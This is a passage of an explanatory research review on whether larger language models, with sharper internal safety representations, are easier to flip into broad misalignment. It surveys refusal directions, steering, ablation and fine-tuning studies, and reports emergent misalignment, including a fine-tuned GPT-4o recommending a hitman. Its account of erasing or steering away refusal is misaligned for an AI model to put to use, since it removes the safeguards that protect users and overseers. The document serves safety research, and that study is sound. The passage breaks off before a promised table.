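# Do sharper internal representations of safety concepts make larger language models easier to flip?

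## What is the claim, and what does it mean for a concept to be a direction?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At every layer, the model computes a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer, and its length is the model's hidden dimension. The hidden dimension is 5,120 in one 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and it is usually higher in larger models. The model computes new activations for each text using its weights, the billions of numbers that stay fixed after training.

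### Concepts as directions

An activation with 5,120 entries is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Much research on the internals of language models assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. When the concept is present, the point sits further along that direction than it otherwise would, whatever else the text is about. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, lists truthfulness among the concepts for which researchers have found such a direction.

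Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offered a reason why models represent concepts as directions even though nobody designed them to. They built a simplified mathematical model in which hidden concepts generate the text, and showed that two ordinary parts of training together favour linear representations: the goal of predicting the next token, and the tendency of gradient descent (the standard training algorithm) to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. They then confirmed some of the theory's predictions on Meta's LLaMA-2. The word "direction" can still mean different things, however. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same.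 If a stretched copy of an activation space counts as equivalent to the original, lengths in that space don't mean much, which is a problem for people who want to compare lengths between a small model and a large one.

The usual way to find a direction is almost embarrassingly simple. Take two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, run the model on both, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, average each set, and subtract:

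$$r = \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}$$

If activations had only two entries, and prompts with the concept averaged (3, 1) while prompts without it averaged (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), and the concept would lie along the first axis. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computes this difference for harmful and harmless instructions. The result is a candidate for the refusal direction, whose strength governs whether a model declines a request. There, the vector's direction shows how the two averages differ, and its length shows how far apart they are. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still uses this method, with 450 prompts of each kind, but then rescales the difference to length one, which keeps the direction and discards the distance.

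The same subtraction also gives a persona direction, which tracks the character the model is playing, such as the helpful assistant or a malicious figure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the difference in means between two groups of responses.

One weakness of the method is that it picks up every difference between the two sets, including ones the researcher didn't have in mind. Harmful prompts are dangerous, but models also tend to refuse them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports a different direction for each. Pushing harmless requests along either direction made Llama 3 refuse them, but the pushes led to opposite behaviours in a prompting task designed to distinguish the two. A finding about one safety concept therefore may not apply to another.

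### The tools

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. Researchers train it on activations with known labels and test it on activations left out of training. If it classifies those accurately, the concept can be read from the activations with this simple rule.

Steering, unlike probing, changes the model's activations while it runs. We add a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$, and see how the output changes.

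A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without anyone choosing a concept beforehand. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features from a very long list, each with its own direction. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They named one feature "toxic persona" after the kind of character it represents.

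Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller dataset. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns only a correction, $W' = W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. The rank is the length of their shorter side. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, a rank of 32 means about 330,000 trainable numbers instead of 26 million. At rank one, the correction shifts the matrix's output along the same direction for every input, and only the size of the shift varies. A rank-one LoRA is therefore close to a steering vector whose strength training has made depend on the input.

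### Emergent misalignment

The hypothesis is meant to explain what researchers call emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) discovered it by accident in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security vulnerability. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code, more than 80% of the time, but it also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. When a user wrote that she'd had enough of her husband and asked what to do, the model suggested that having him killed could be a fresh start and recommended a hitman.

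On a selected set of evaluation questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that this set had only eight questions, chosen after the fact, and that the rate on the 48 pre-registered questions was 6%. The effect doesn't require large changes to the weights. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, cite earlier work that produced it with a single rank-one adapter.

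In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for vulnerabilities, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues took this as a sign that the effect depends on the perceived intent behind the data. They also compared their models with models fine-tuned to stop refusing. Those models complied with harmful requests but were not broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests and gave malicious answers to innocent ones. Loss of refusal and emergent misalignment are therefore different failures. In this report, a flip is a broad change from aligned to misaligned behaviour, so a model that only stops refusing hasn't flipped.

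### The hypothesis

The plainest published statement of the idea that size and sharpness make flips easier is in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, from 2025, which its author revised that November. The main argument of the post isn't about size. It proposes that models form representations of aligned and misaligned behaviour during training, that fine-tuning data which conflict with the aligned one work as a cue that somebody wants a different stance, and that the model then takes up the matching role everywhere. One piece of evidence for this is how quickly the damage can be undone, with about 120 corrective examples in one case. (Quick reversal is also what one would expect if fine-tuning had just pushed the activations along a single direction, with no inference of any kind, so it doesn't favour the post's account over that one.)

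An addendum on why larger models misalign more easily contains two separate suggestions. The first is that larger models are better at detecting that the new data contradict their earlier training, and so more readily treat the contradiction as deliberate. The second, which is geometric, is that scale seems to improve the separation between the representations of different behavioural modes. If aligned and misaligned personas have more distinct activation patterns in larger models, "even small gradient updates could trigger the behavioral switches."

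This is conjecture, as the post acknowledges. It calls for direct tests and says that other explanations remain viable, including a simple shift in the distribution of the model's outputs and the amplification of latent features without any inference about roles. None of the post's five predictions compares models of different sizes, so none of them tests the geometric suggestion. Amplification of latent features would fit well with that suggestion, since the idea is that a cleaner feature is easier to amplify. The suggestion about noticing contradictions is a stronger rival, because it predicts the same trend with size without requiring a change in geometry.

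The cause of emergent misalignment is also contested in the wider field. Domingues and colleagues describe three competing explanations: a latent persona that fine-tuning strengthens, the intent or context implied by the data, and properties of the training process. The evidence for each comes from a different mix of models, data and training set-ups, so the explanations are hard to test against one another.

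### What "sharp" can mean

"More distinct" and "cleaner" could refer to at least three properties of a concept.

Separability is how well a linear rule can distinguish activations with the concept from those without it. It depends on the gap between the centres of the two groups relative to the spread within each. If both groups are bell-shaped and equally wide, the best linear rule gets 84% of cases right when the gap is two standard deviations, and about 98% when it is four. Accuracy can barely improve after that, so two models whose probes both score 99% may still differ a good deal in the size of the gap relative to the spread.

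Concentration is how few directions account for the concept's effect on behaviour. Refusal might depend on one direction, or on fifty that each contribute a little, and a probe could score equally well in both cases.

Causal leverage is how much behaviour changes when someone moves the activations a set distance along the direction. Measuring it requires a unit of distance. Wang and colleagues measure steering strength relative to the typical size of activations at the layer. This is a sensible choice, but a different unit could change which of two models of different sizes has more leverage.

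There is direct evidence that separability and leverage don't have to go together. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer factual questions deceptively. Using an SAE, they ranked the model's features once by how strongly the probe weighted them and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features from this overlap changed the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller on held-out statements, at 12% for the overlap and 8.5% for the probe-only features, and the result covers one concept in one model.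 Still, it shows that the features that make a concept readable can be mostly different from those that drive the answer.

Other work finds mismatches between what can be read from a model's activations and what can be changed by steering. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examines failures in medical language models that a probe can detect but a fixed steering vector doesn't correct. It also cites a similar case in tool-using agents, where the probe was almost perfect but the model still failed to act. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the reverse, that adding a vector could make a model perform a task even when applying the model's own output layer to the activations did not recover the relevant information. This is a stricter test than a trained probe, so the activations may have contained some of the missing information in another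 form.

### Ways to flip a model

Researchers can also intervene in three places: the activations, the weights and the prompt. Wang and colleagues changed the activations directly when they steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature and got misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged and affects the activations indirectly, as input to the model. The LessWrong post *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* examines whether examples in the prompt alone can have the same effect as fine-tuning. It builds on a proposal that prompting and steering both update the same underlying belief about which persona is active.

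If that proposal is right, a model that is easy to flip by one route should be easy to flip by the others. Comparisons between models shouldn't assume this, because the effort is measured differently for each route, as distance in activation space, training steps, or tokens. The routes can also interact. *Conditional misalignment* describes models whose fine-tuning included countermeasures against emergent misalignment. They behaved well on standard questions but badly when the questions contained cues from the training data, so the effect of the changed weights was visible only with the right prompt.

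### The links

With the terms pulled apart, the hypothesis is a chain of claims, and each of them could fail without the others.

The argument makes four claims. The first is that larger models hold safety concepts more sharply, in at least one of the senses above. The second is that a sharper concept is easier to flip, other things being equal. The third, which can be observed, is that larger models flip more under the same push. The fourth is that their sharper concepts cause this trend.

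People who argue for this chain tend to mean different things by it. The LessWrong addendum connects separability with fine-tuning. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, connect separability with steering and call this the "paradox of linear separability". Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that models whose alignment is concentrated along one direction lose the most alignment under fine-tuning. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't automatically support the other two.

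Even if both links are supported, larger models may not be easier to flip. Suppose that across a set of models, size correlated with sharpness at 0.7 and sharpness correlated with ease of flipping at 0.7, which would both be strong results in this field. The correlation between size and ease of flipping could still be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, so there might be no trend at all.

The trend is little evidence of its cause, because larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than size. They have often seen more text or had different safety training, and a LoRA of fixed rank is a smaller share of a larger matrix. Any of these could change how readily a model flips. Schreiber and Goldstein found that another such factor, how well aligned a model was before fine-tuning, predicted how far its alignment fell even after they controlled for size. To show that sharper concepts make models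 easier to flip, researchers would have to vary a concept's sharpness while holding size fixed and see whether flipping changes, or compare large and small models whose concepts are equally sharp and see whether the difference in flipping goes away.

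## Would a sharper concept be easier to flip in principle?

A sharper concept could be easier or harder to flip. If a model holds a concept along one clean direction, anyone who wants to change the behaviour can tell where to push. But if the model also separates harmful from harmless prompts by a wide margin, they have to push further. A small calculation shows that both can be true of the same model. The toy model in this section and its arithmetic are this reference's own illustration, not a published result.

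### Distance to the threshold

Suppose a model refuses a prompt whenever $s$, the projection of its activation onto one direction, is above 0. For harmful prompts, $s$ follows a bell curve centred on $+m$, and for harmless ones, a bell curve centred on $-m$. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, which we call the noise. The centres are $2m$ apart, so a larger $m$ means better separability.

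If we shift every activation by $t$ against the direction, the model still refuses a share $\Phi(m - t)$ of harmful prompts, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

| | $m = 1$ | $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused at the start | 84% | 99.9% |
| Push that brings refusal down to 10%, in units of noise | 2.28 | 4.28 |
| The same push as a multiple of the gap | 1.14 | 0.71 |

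The sharper concept requires a larger push in units of noise, but a smaller push as a fraction of the gap. This holds for any two values of $m$, because the push to 10% is $m + 1.28$, which rises with $m$, and its ratio to the gap is $0.5 + 0.64/m$, which falls as $m$ rises.

Neither yardstick is wrong, but experimenters often choose one without comment. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) steered models along a refusal direction and set the strength to the length of the difference in means, which is a push of one whole gap. In the toy model, that push takes refusal from 84% to 16% when $m = 1$, and from 99.9% to 0.1% when $m = 3$. The sharper concept would look far more fragile, but its activations would have moved three times as far.

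A sharper concept would also seem to fail more suddenly. Refusal drops from 80% to 10% over 2.12 units of noise whatever $m$ is, which is 106% of the gap for the blunt concept but only 35% for the sharp one. Someone who raised the strength in steps of a tenth of the gap would see refusal for the sharp concept stay high for three steps and then fall steeply over the next few.

A third way to measure the push is relative to the typical length of an activation, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-4o. If every coordinate has noise of size 1, activations are about 64 long in 4,096 dimensions and 128 long in 16,384. The push needed to reach 10% is then 3.6% of the activation length for a small model with $m = 1$ and 4,096 dimensions, and nearly the same, 3.3%, for a large model with $m = 3$ and 16,384 dimensions.

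Some experiments erase the projection instead of shifting it. If $s$ becomes 0 for every prompt, no prompt clears the threshold and the model stops refusing, however large the margin $m$ was.

### Finding the direction

In the toy model so far, the person pushing knows the true direction. In practice they have to estimate it from examples, which is clearly easier when the concept is sharper.

Suppose the activations have $D$ dimensions with noise of size 1 in each, and the researcher subtracts the average of $n$ harmless prompts from the average of $n$ harmful ones. The true difference has a squared length of $4m^2$. Each average carries leftover noise with variance $1/n$ per coordinate, so their difference carries $2/n$, which adds up to $2D/n$ over all the coordinates. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction is therefore about

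$$\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{4m^2}{4m^2 + 2D/n}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 128 examples of each kind, the cosine is about 0.24 for $m = 1$ and 0.60 for $m = 3$. A cosine of 0.24 means only 24% of the length of any push acts on $s$. The rest goes into unrelated directions and may well damage the model's other abilities.

This reverses the earlier result that the sharp concept was harder to flip when the push was measured in units of noise. Reducing refusal to 10% along the estimated direction now takes a total push of 9.4 units for the blunt concept and 7.1 for the sharp one. With many more examples, the sharp concept becomes harder to flip again. The crossover is at about 500 examples of each kind, close to the 450 prompts that *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* used, so we can't assume that real experiments fall clearly on one side of it.

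A larger hidden dimension makes the estimate less accurate. If $m$ stays at 3 while $D$ rises from 4,096 to 16,384, the cosine falls from 0.60 to 0.35, and $m$ would have to double to make up for it. These exact numbers shouldn't be applied to any actual model, because real activations don't have equal noise in every coordinate. Teo and colleagues infer instead that an effective direction is harder to find in fewer dimensions. They base this on a bound on linear classifiers that grows with $\sqrt{D/N}$ for $N$ examples, but that bound measures a classifier's capacity to fit noise as well as signal.

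Some evidence comes from a single model, which keeps size out of the comparison. For the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked more reliably for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction. It also worked more reliably when the pairs of examples differed in similar directions, which roughly corresponds to low noise in the toy model.

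This supports the claim that sharper concepts are easier to steer, but only as a correlation across behaviours that differ in more than their separability. If the steering vectors keep their original length, a better-separated behaviour also gets a longer push, as in the example above where the push spans the whole gap.

Braun also built steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. The toy model offers one possible explanation. Two independent estimates that each have a cosine of 0.6 with the true direction have a cosine of only about 0.36 with each other, but they move $s$ by the same amount. Braun interprets the result differently, as a sign that many behaviours aren't well described by a single linear direction.

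### Backup signals

The argument also depends on whether the model has only one signal to lose.

Suppose a model has three independent signals that can each trigger refusal, and each fires on 84% of harmful prompts. The model fails to refuse only when none of them fires, so it refuses 99.6% of harmful prompts. If it loses one signal, it still refuses 97.4%. A model with only one such signal would refuse 84% of harmful prompts, and none if it lost that signal.

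However, each signal also fires on 16% of harmless prompts, so a model that refuses whenever any of the three fires would refuse 40% of those prompts. Adding the signals and comparing the total with a threshold avoids this. That rule classifies 95.8% of prompts correctly with three signals and 92.1% with two, compared with 84% in the single-signal model. A concept can therefore become more separable while becoming less fragile, because a probe trained on all three signals would read it much more accurately than in the single-signal model, and losing any one signal would matter far less.

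A single push can still overcome all three signals if they sit in the same layer. The difference in means then points along all of them, so a shift in that direction weakens them together. If any one signal is enough to trigger refusal, reducing refusal to 10% takes a total push of 4.9 units of noise, about twice the 2.28 needed for a single signal. Redundancy helps most against an intervention that acts on only one signal.

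Wollschläger and colleagues report several refusal directions that work independently of one another. If larger models had more of these backup directions, higher separability could make them harder to flip, contrary to the hypothesis.

### When the push comes from training

Fine-tuning doesn't require anyone to estimate a direction. For each training example, the algorithm computes how a small change to each weight would change the loss, which is the error on that example. These numbers form the example's gradient, and the algorithm adjusts the weights according to the average gradient over many examples.

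Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that this averaging explains much of what networks learn. The gradients of different examples reinforce each other where they agree and mostly cancel where they don't. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, illustrate this with a linear model that has six inputs and four training examples. Each example has one input of its own and shares the sixth input with all the others. In the average gradient, the component for the shared input is four times as strong as the component for any private input, so training changes its weight the most. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) has a lemma that similarly contrasts gradients that share a component with gradients that point in random directions.

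The factor of four is the number of examples. In the 6,000 insecure-code examples of Betley and colleagues, a component shared by all of them would be 6,000 times as strong as any private one, and about 77 times as strong as all the private ones combined. If "write as a malicious assistant would" were such a component, a narrow dataset could push a model a long way in that direction. But the examples also share a programming language, a format and a style, and those components add up in the same way.

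The strength of the shared component depends on how much a small move along the direction lowers the loss. This is closer to causal leverage than to separability, but the toy model connects the two. Let $\Phi(m - t)$ now be the probability that the model refuses a given harmful prompt, and suppose we train it to comply by adjusting $t$ alone, using the standard loss (minus the logarithm of the probability of complying). At the start, the gradient is 1.5 for $m = 1$ and 3.3 for $m = 3$, because this loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The model with the sharper concept therefore takes only about a fifth longer to reach 10% refusal, even though it has nearly twice as far to go. Training removes most of the advantage that a wide margin gives against a fixed push, but doesn't make the wide margin a disadvantage.

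*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looked directly for the shared component in emergent misalignment, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The main measure was how much more probability the model gives to a misaligned answer than to an aligned one on questions unrelated to the training data. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change this margin. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, a step on insecure code would raise it more than a step on the same code presented as educational. The first-step values also predicted how the margin changed over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

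This is decent evidence that a route to misalignment exists before training begins, but much weaker evidence that malicious data are especially likely to move a model along it. The difference between the two kinds of code was about 7% of their shared effect. The gradient from ordinary, harmless chat lined up with the margin slightly better than the gradient from insecure code. When Nadaf had another model judge the answers after fine-tuning, the models trained on educational code did, if anything, worse, with 4.5% to 8.0% of their answers judged misaligned, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the models trained on insecure code.

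Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. They found that the shifts on training prompts overlapped moderately or highly with the shifts on unrelated evaluation prompts, as one would expect if training moves a model along a direction that many topics share.

Nadaf also measured curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their original values, and found no flat direction that would explain why misalignment comes so easily. A set of eight weight directions taken from the updates of three misaligned models had about seven times the total curvature of a random set, and most of it was in a few of the eight. So a small movement in these directions changes a lot, which looks like high leverage and high concentration. High curvature would also tend to hold the weights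 in place if training still optimised the original loss, but narrow fine-tuning optimises a loss on new data instead. With only one model, there's no way to tell whether any of this grows with size.

### How many dimensions does fine-tuning need?

An older line of research does compare sizes. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how few numbers one has to adjust in order to fine-tune a model. They froze the original weights $\theta_0$ and trained only a short vector $v$ of length $d$, which a fixed random projection $P$ spread over all the weights:

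$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(v).$$

The smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning is the task's intrinsic dimension for that model. On a paraphrase recognition task, it was 896 for Facebook's RoBERTa-Base and 207 for the larger RoBERTa-Large. Intrinsic dimension also fell steadily while a RoBERTa-Base was trained from scratch, and across a wide range of published models it tended to be lower in models with more parameters.

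These models are tiny by current standards, and the trend was not fully consistent. With a simpler version of the projection, BERT-Large needed more dimensions than BERT-Base on the paraphrase task (2,493 against 1,861). Aghajanyan and colleagues say the right experiment would train the same kind of model at many sizes, but they didn't have the resources to do it.

Researchers now tend to use LoRA instead of random projections and count the trainable numbers in the smallest adapter that reaches a target, as *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) does. The most relevant recent result is in Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They designed an adapter that can shrink to a single trainable number and used it to teach Qwen2.5 models mathematics through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Larger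 models needed fewer trainable numbers to get within 95% of full fine-tuning performance.

A target of this kind favors larger models, which start closer to it. But the trend remains when we count only the improvement. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters gave the 7-billion-parameter model about 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, while training 16 gave the 3-billion-parameter model about 29%.

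It is tempting to read this as direct support for the hypothesis, and I don't think it is.

Supervised fine-tuning, which produces emergent misalignment in most experiments, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable numbers as Qwen models, so the model family matters as well as size. Morris and colleagues also suggest that the models may already have had the knowledge and only changed their style, for instance by writing longer answers. A flip might work in a similar way. On one account, a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn bad data item by item, so it uses a persona direction that already exists. A mathematics score can't show whether this happens, and a count of trainable numbers doesn't show how much each one changed.

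*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) provides evidence on both sides. Gan and Isola added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often the altered model did better on a given task. Improvements were more common in larger models, so larger models have more useful changes close to their original weights. But the altered models that improved on one task got worse at others, and this specialisation also rose with size. If small weight changes have narrower effects in larger models, a small random update should be less likely to cause anything as broad as a flip, although fine-tuning on bad data is far from random.

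### What the hypothesis predicts

If larger models are easier to flip because their concepts are sharper, we should see most of the following:

1. Safety concepts are more separable in larger models.
2. Refusal rests on as few directions in large models as in small ones, or fewer. If the number grows, backup signals could cancel the effect of a cleaner concept.
3. Narrow fine-tuning moves a model along a direction that it already had.
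4. A push of a fixed fraction of the gap changes larger models more. In units of noise the toy model predicts the reverse, so a steering result means little without its yardstick.
5. The same fine-tuning flips larger models more often, and the difference shrinks when we compare models whose concepts are equally sharp.
6. Models that flip easily under fine-tuning also flip easily under a prompt.
7. An easy flip is easy to reverse.

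The last prediction follows from the symmetry of the toy model, where undoing a shift of $t$ takes an equal shift in the opposite direction. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this prediction by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In the initial results, forty safe examples appeared to reduce misalignment sharply, and the second round of risky advice did not appear to bring it back.

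Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. The 120 corrective examples that the LessWrong post cites as evidence of quick reversal should be checked for the same difference in length. A fair test would match the two datasets for length and style, count the examples needed in each direction, and repeat this at several model sizes. Rao and colleagues used only one size.

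## Do larger models represent abstract concepts more cleanly?

The hypothesis holds only if safety concepts are more separable in larger models. Some of the evidence for a trend with size concerns a different abstract concept, truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran short factual statements through Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The statements in each dataset followed one template, such as "x is larger than y", so they differed mainly in the numbers or names they contained and in whether they were true. They then plotted the models' activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most.

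### One direction for many kinds of truth

Model size clearly affected the results for number comparisons. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true statements separated from false ones, but true "larger than" statements lay on the same side as false "smaller than" statements. Only the 70-billion model had a single axis that separated true from false for both types of statement.

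The reversal in the middle model suggests that it had a direction for something that merely correlates with truth in some datasets. Marks and Tegmark discuss close association as one candidate. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so both "Beijing is in China" and the false statement "Beijing is not in China" would score high.

Marks and Tegmark found the same trend when they trained probes on one kind of statement and tested them on others. The probes transferred better in larger models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false. Text likelihood alone doesn't explain these results. For negated statements about cities, the 70-billion-parameter model tended to give true statements a lower probability than false ones (a correlation of −0.63), and probes trained to separate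 likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some datasets of this kind.

Emergent misalignment would need this kind of sharpness, in which a single direction separates good conduct from bad across topics. A direction that did so only in code couldn't spread misbehaviour from code to marital advice.

It is much less clear that larger models are also easier to push along the direction. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations by the gap between true and false statements, as the probe measures it, and scored how far the model's true-or-false answer moved, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a complete change. They found one direction by logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, on statements about cities. Pushing false statements towards true along it scored 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter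 model, so the larger model looks easier to push. But when they used the difference in means from the same statements, the scores were 0.77 and 0.58, which makes the larger model look harder to push.

### How a truth direction forms

Training may produce a truth direction because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) found that in a set of annotated news articles, two events mentioned in the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that tracks whether a text has been reliable so far can therefore predict the rest better. This is close to the idea of a persona, since the model in effect infers what sort of author wrote the text.

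Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the architecture behind current language models. They trained it on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both attributes were correct in 99% of the sequences and random in the rest. The network memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 batches of training data, but the linear separation between true and false sequences appeared only after about 7,500 batches, and did so abruptly.

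A simplified version of the network combines the attribute predicted from the subject with the attribute in the input, giving them opposite signs. If the two match, they partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. A transformer then rescales activations to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in position that a linear rule can detect.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers, with two to nine layers, on natural sentences, and memorisation again came before separation. If the same is true of large models, the cleaner truth direction in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 may be due more to how many facts the model has memorised than to how many dimensions it has. The experiments can't settle this, because all the transformers had a hidden dimension of 256.

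Larger models may have little room to improve on how a medium-sized model represents simple facts. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe was more than 95% accurate at separating true from false statements about which language a person speaks, in all the middle and late layers.

### More directions, not fewer

A concept can also spread over more directions as models grow. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters whether simple statements were true. Erasing a single direction from the activations changed 98.6% to 100% of the correct answers at every model size.

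Next, they searched for sets of up to five perpendicular directions where erasing any mixture of them would have the same effect. In the models with 7 billion parameters or more, erasing random mixtures of five directions changed 97% to 100% of answers. It changed 65% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 27% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Yu and colleagues also remark that true and false statements separate less clearly in plots of the smaller models, though they don't measure the difference. If so, weaker separation did not protect the small models, since erasing one direction worked as well on them as on the large ones. Erasure works the same way in the toy model.

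The extra directions make truth less concentrated in the larger models, which would normally count against the hypothesis. But they don't behave like backup signals, since erasing a single mixture changed the answer. Some of them may not represent truth at all, because the search selected directions for their effect on the answer, and a direction can disrupt an answer for other reasons.

Yu and colleagues also could not use the method to find a valid direction for some concepts, including toxicity, which is more closely related to safety than truth is.

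### Emotion and the hidden dimension

Teo and colleagues make the stronger claim that an abstract concept can have a direction only if the activation space is large enough. They compared model sizes using emotion instead of safety, because the small models had no safety-trained versions. They contrasted prompts about pleasant events, such as a message from a crush who wants to spend time together, with prompts about unpleasant ones, such as a person who promises to meet and doesn't show up.

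In plots of the last layer, the two kinds of prompt formed separate clusters in Qwen 7B and Llama-2-7B, which have more than 3,000 hidden dimensions, but overlapped in Qwen 0.5B and GPT-2 XL, which have fewer than 2,000. Teo and colleagues also trained linear probes and tested them on emotions left out of training. The probes were clearly more accurate in models with more than 2,000 dimensions.

The plots include only four models, so the apparent threshold between 2,000 and 3,000 dimensions may just reflect a gap in the sample. They also show only the first two components, which are the directions of greatest variation, and the concept may lie elsewhere. Teo and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts didn't separate in a two-dimensional plot for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, even though the model reliably refuses harmful requests. Adding a third component separated them. The emotions that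 overlap in Qwen 0.5B might also separate with another component.

The last layer may also be the wrong place to look for abstract concepts. When Yu and colleagues tried each layer in turn, the truth direction had the most effect 60% to 75% of the way through the model, and much less in the last layers.

### What linear rules can fit

Teo and colleagues support their account with the bound on linear classifiers mentioned earlier. It limits Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of rules can fit random labels. Suppose we label $N$ activations +1 or −1 by coin toss, find the linear rule that agrees best with the labels, and average its agreement over many rounds of coin tosses. If the rule's weights have a length of at most $L$ and the activations follow a bell curve in each of $D$ dimensions, then up to a constant factor

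$$\mathfrak{R}_N \lesssim L\sqrt{\frac{D}{N}}.$$

Because the limit rises with $D$, Teo and colleagues expect directions to be harder to find in smaller spaces.

This doesn't follow, because the formula includes no property of the concept and would be the same for a model with a perfect safety direction and a model with none. Also, doubling the number of examples lowers the limit exactly as much as halving the number of dimensions. If a lower limit meant that a direction was harder to find, collecting more examples would make it harder to find, when it should make it easier. Even where a direction exists and is easy to find, the limit doesn't measure how much behaviour changes when someone pushes along it.

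### Compressing the model

The same researchers also used two methods to test whether compressing part of the model made refusal harder to steer.

The first changes how the model attends to earlier tokens. Each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 attention heads, which work in parallel and collect information from other tokens. Teo and colleagues took one head per layer and used a random projection to halve the length of the vectors with which it decides where to attend, from 128 numbers to 64. The second method, the bottleneck, squeezes the whole activation from 4,096 numbers to 2,048 and expands it again, at one point near the start of the model. (An appendix gives the narrow width as 64.)

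They then fine-tuned the compressed models on a few hundred harmful prompts paired with refusals. For the bottleneck, they added harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. As a control, they gave uncompressed models the same training. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

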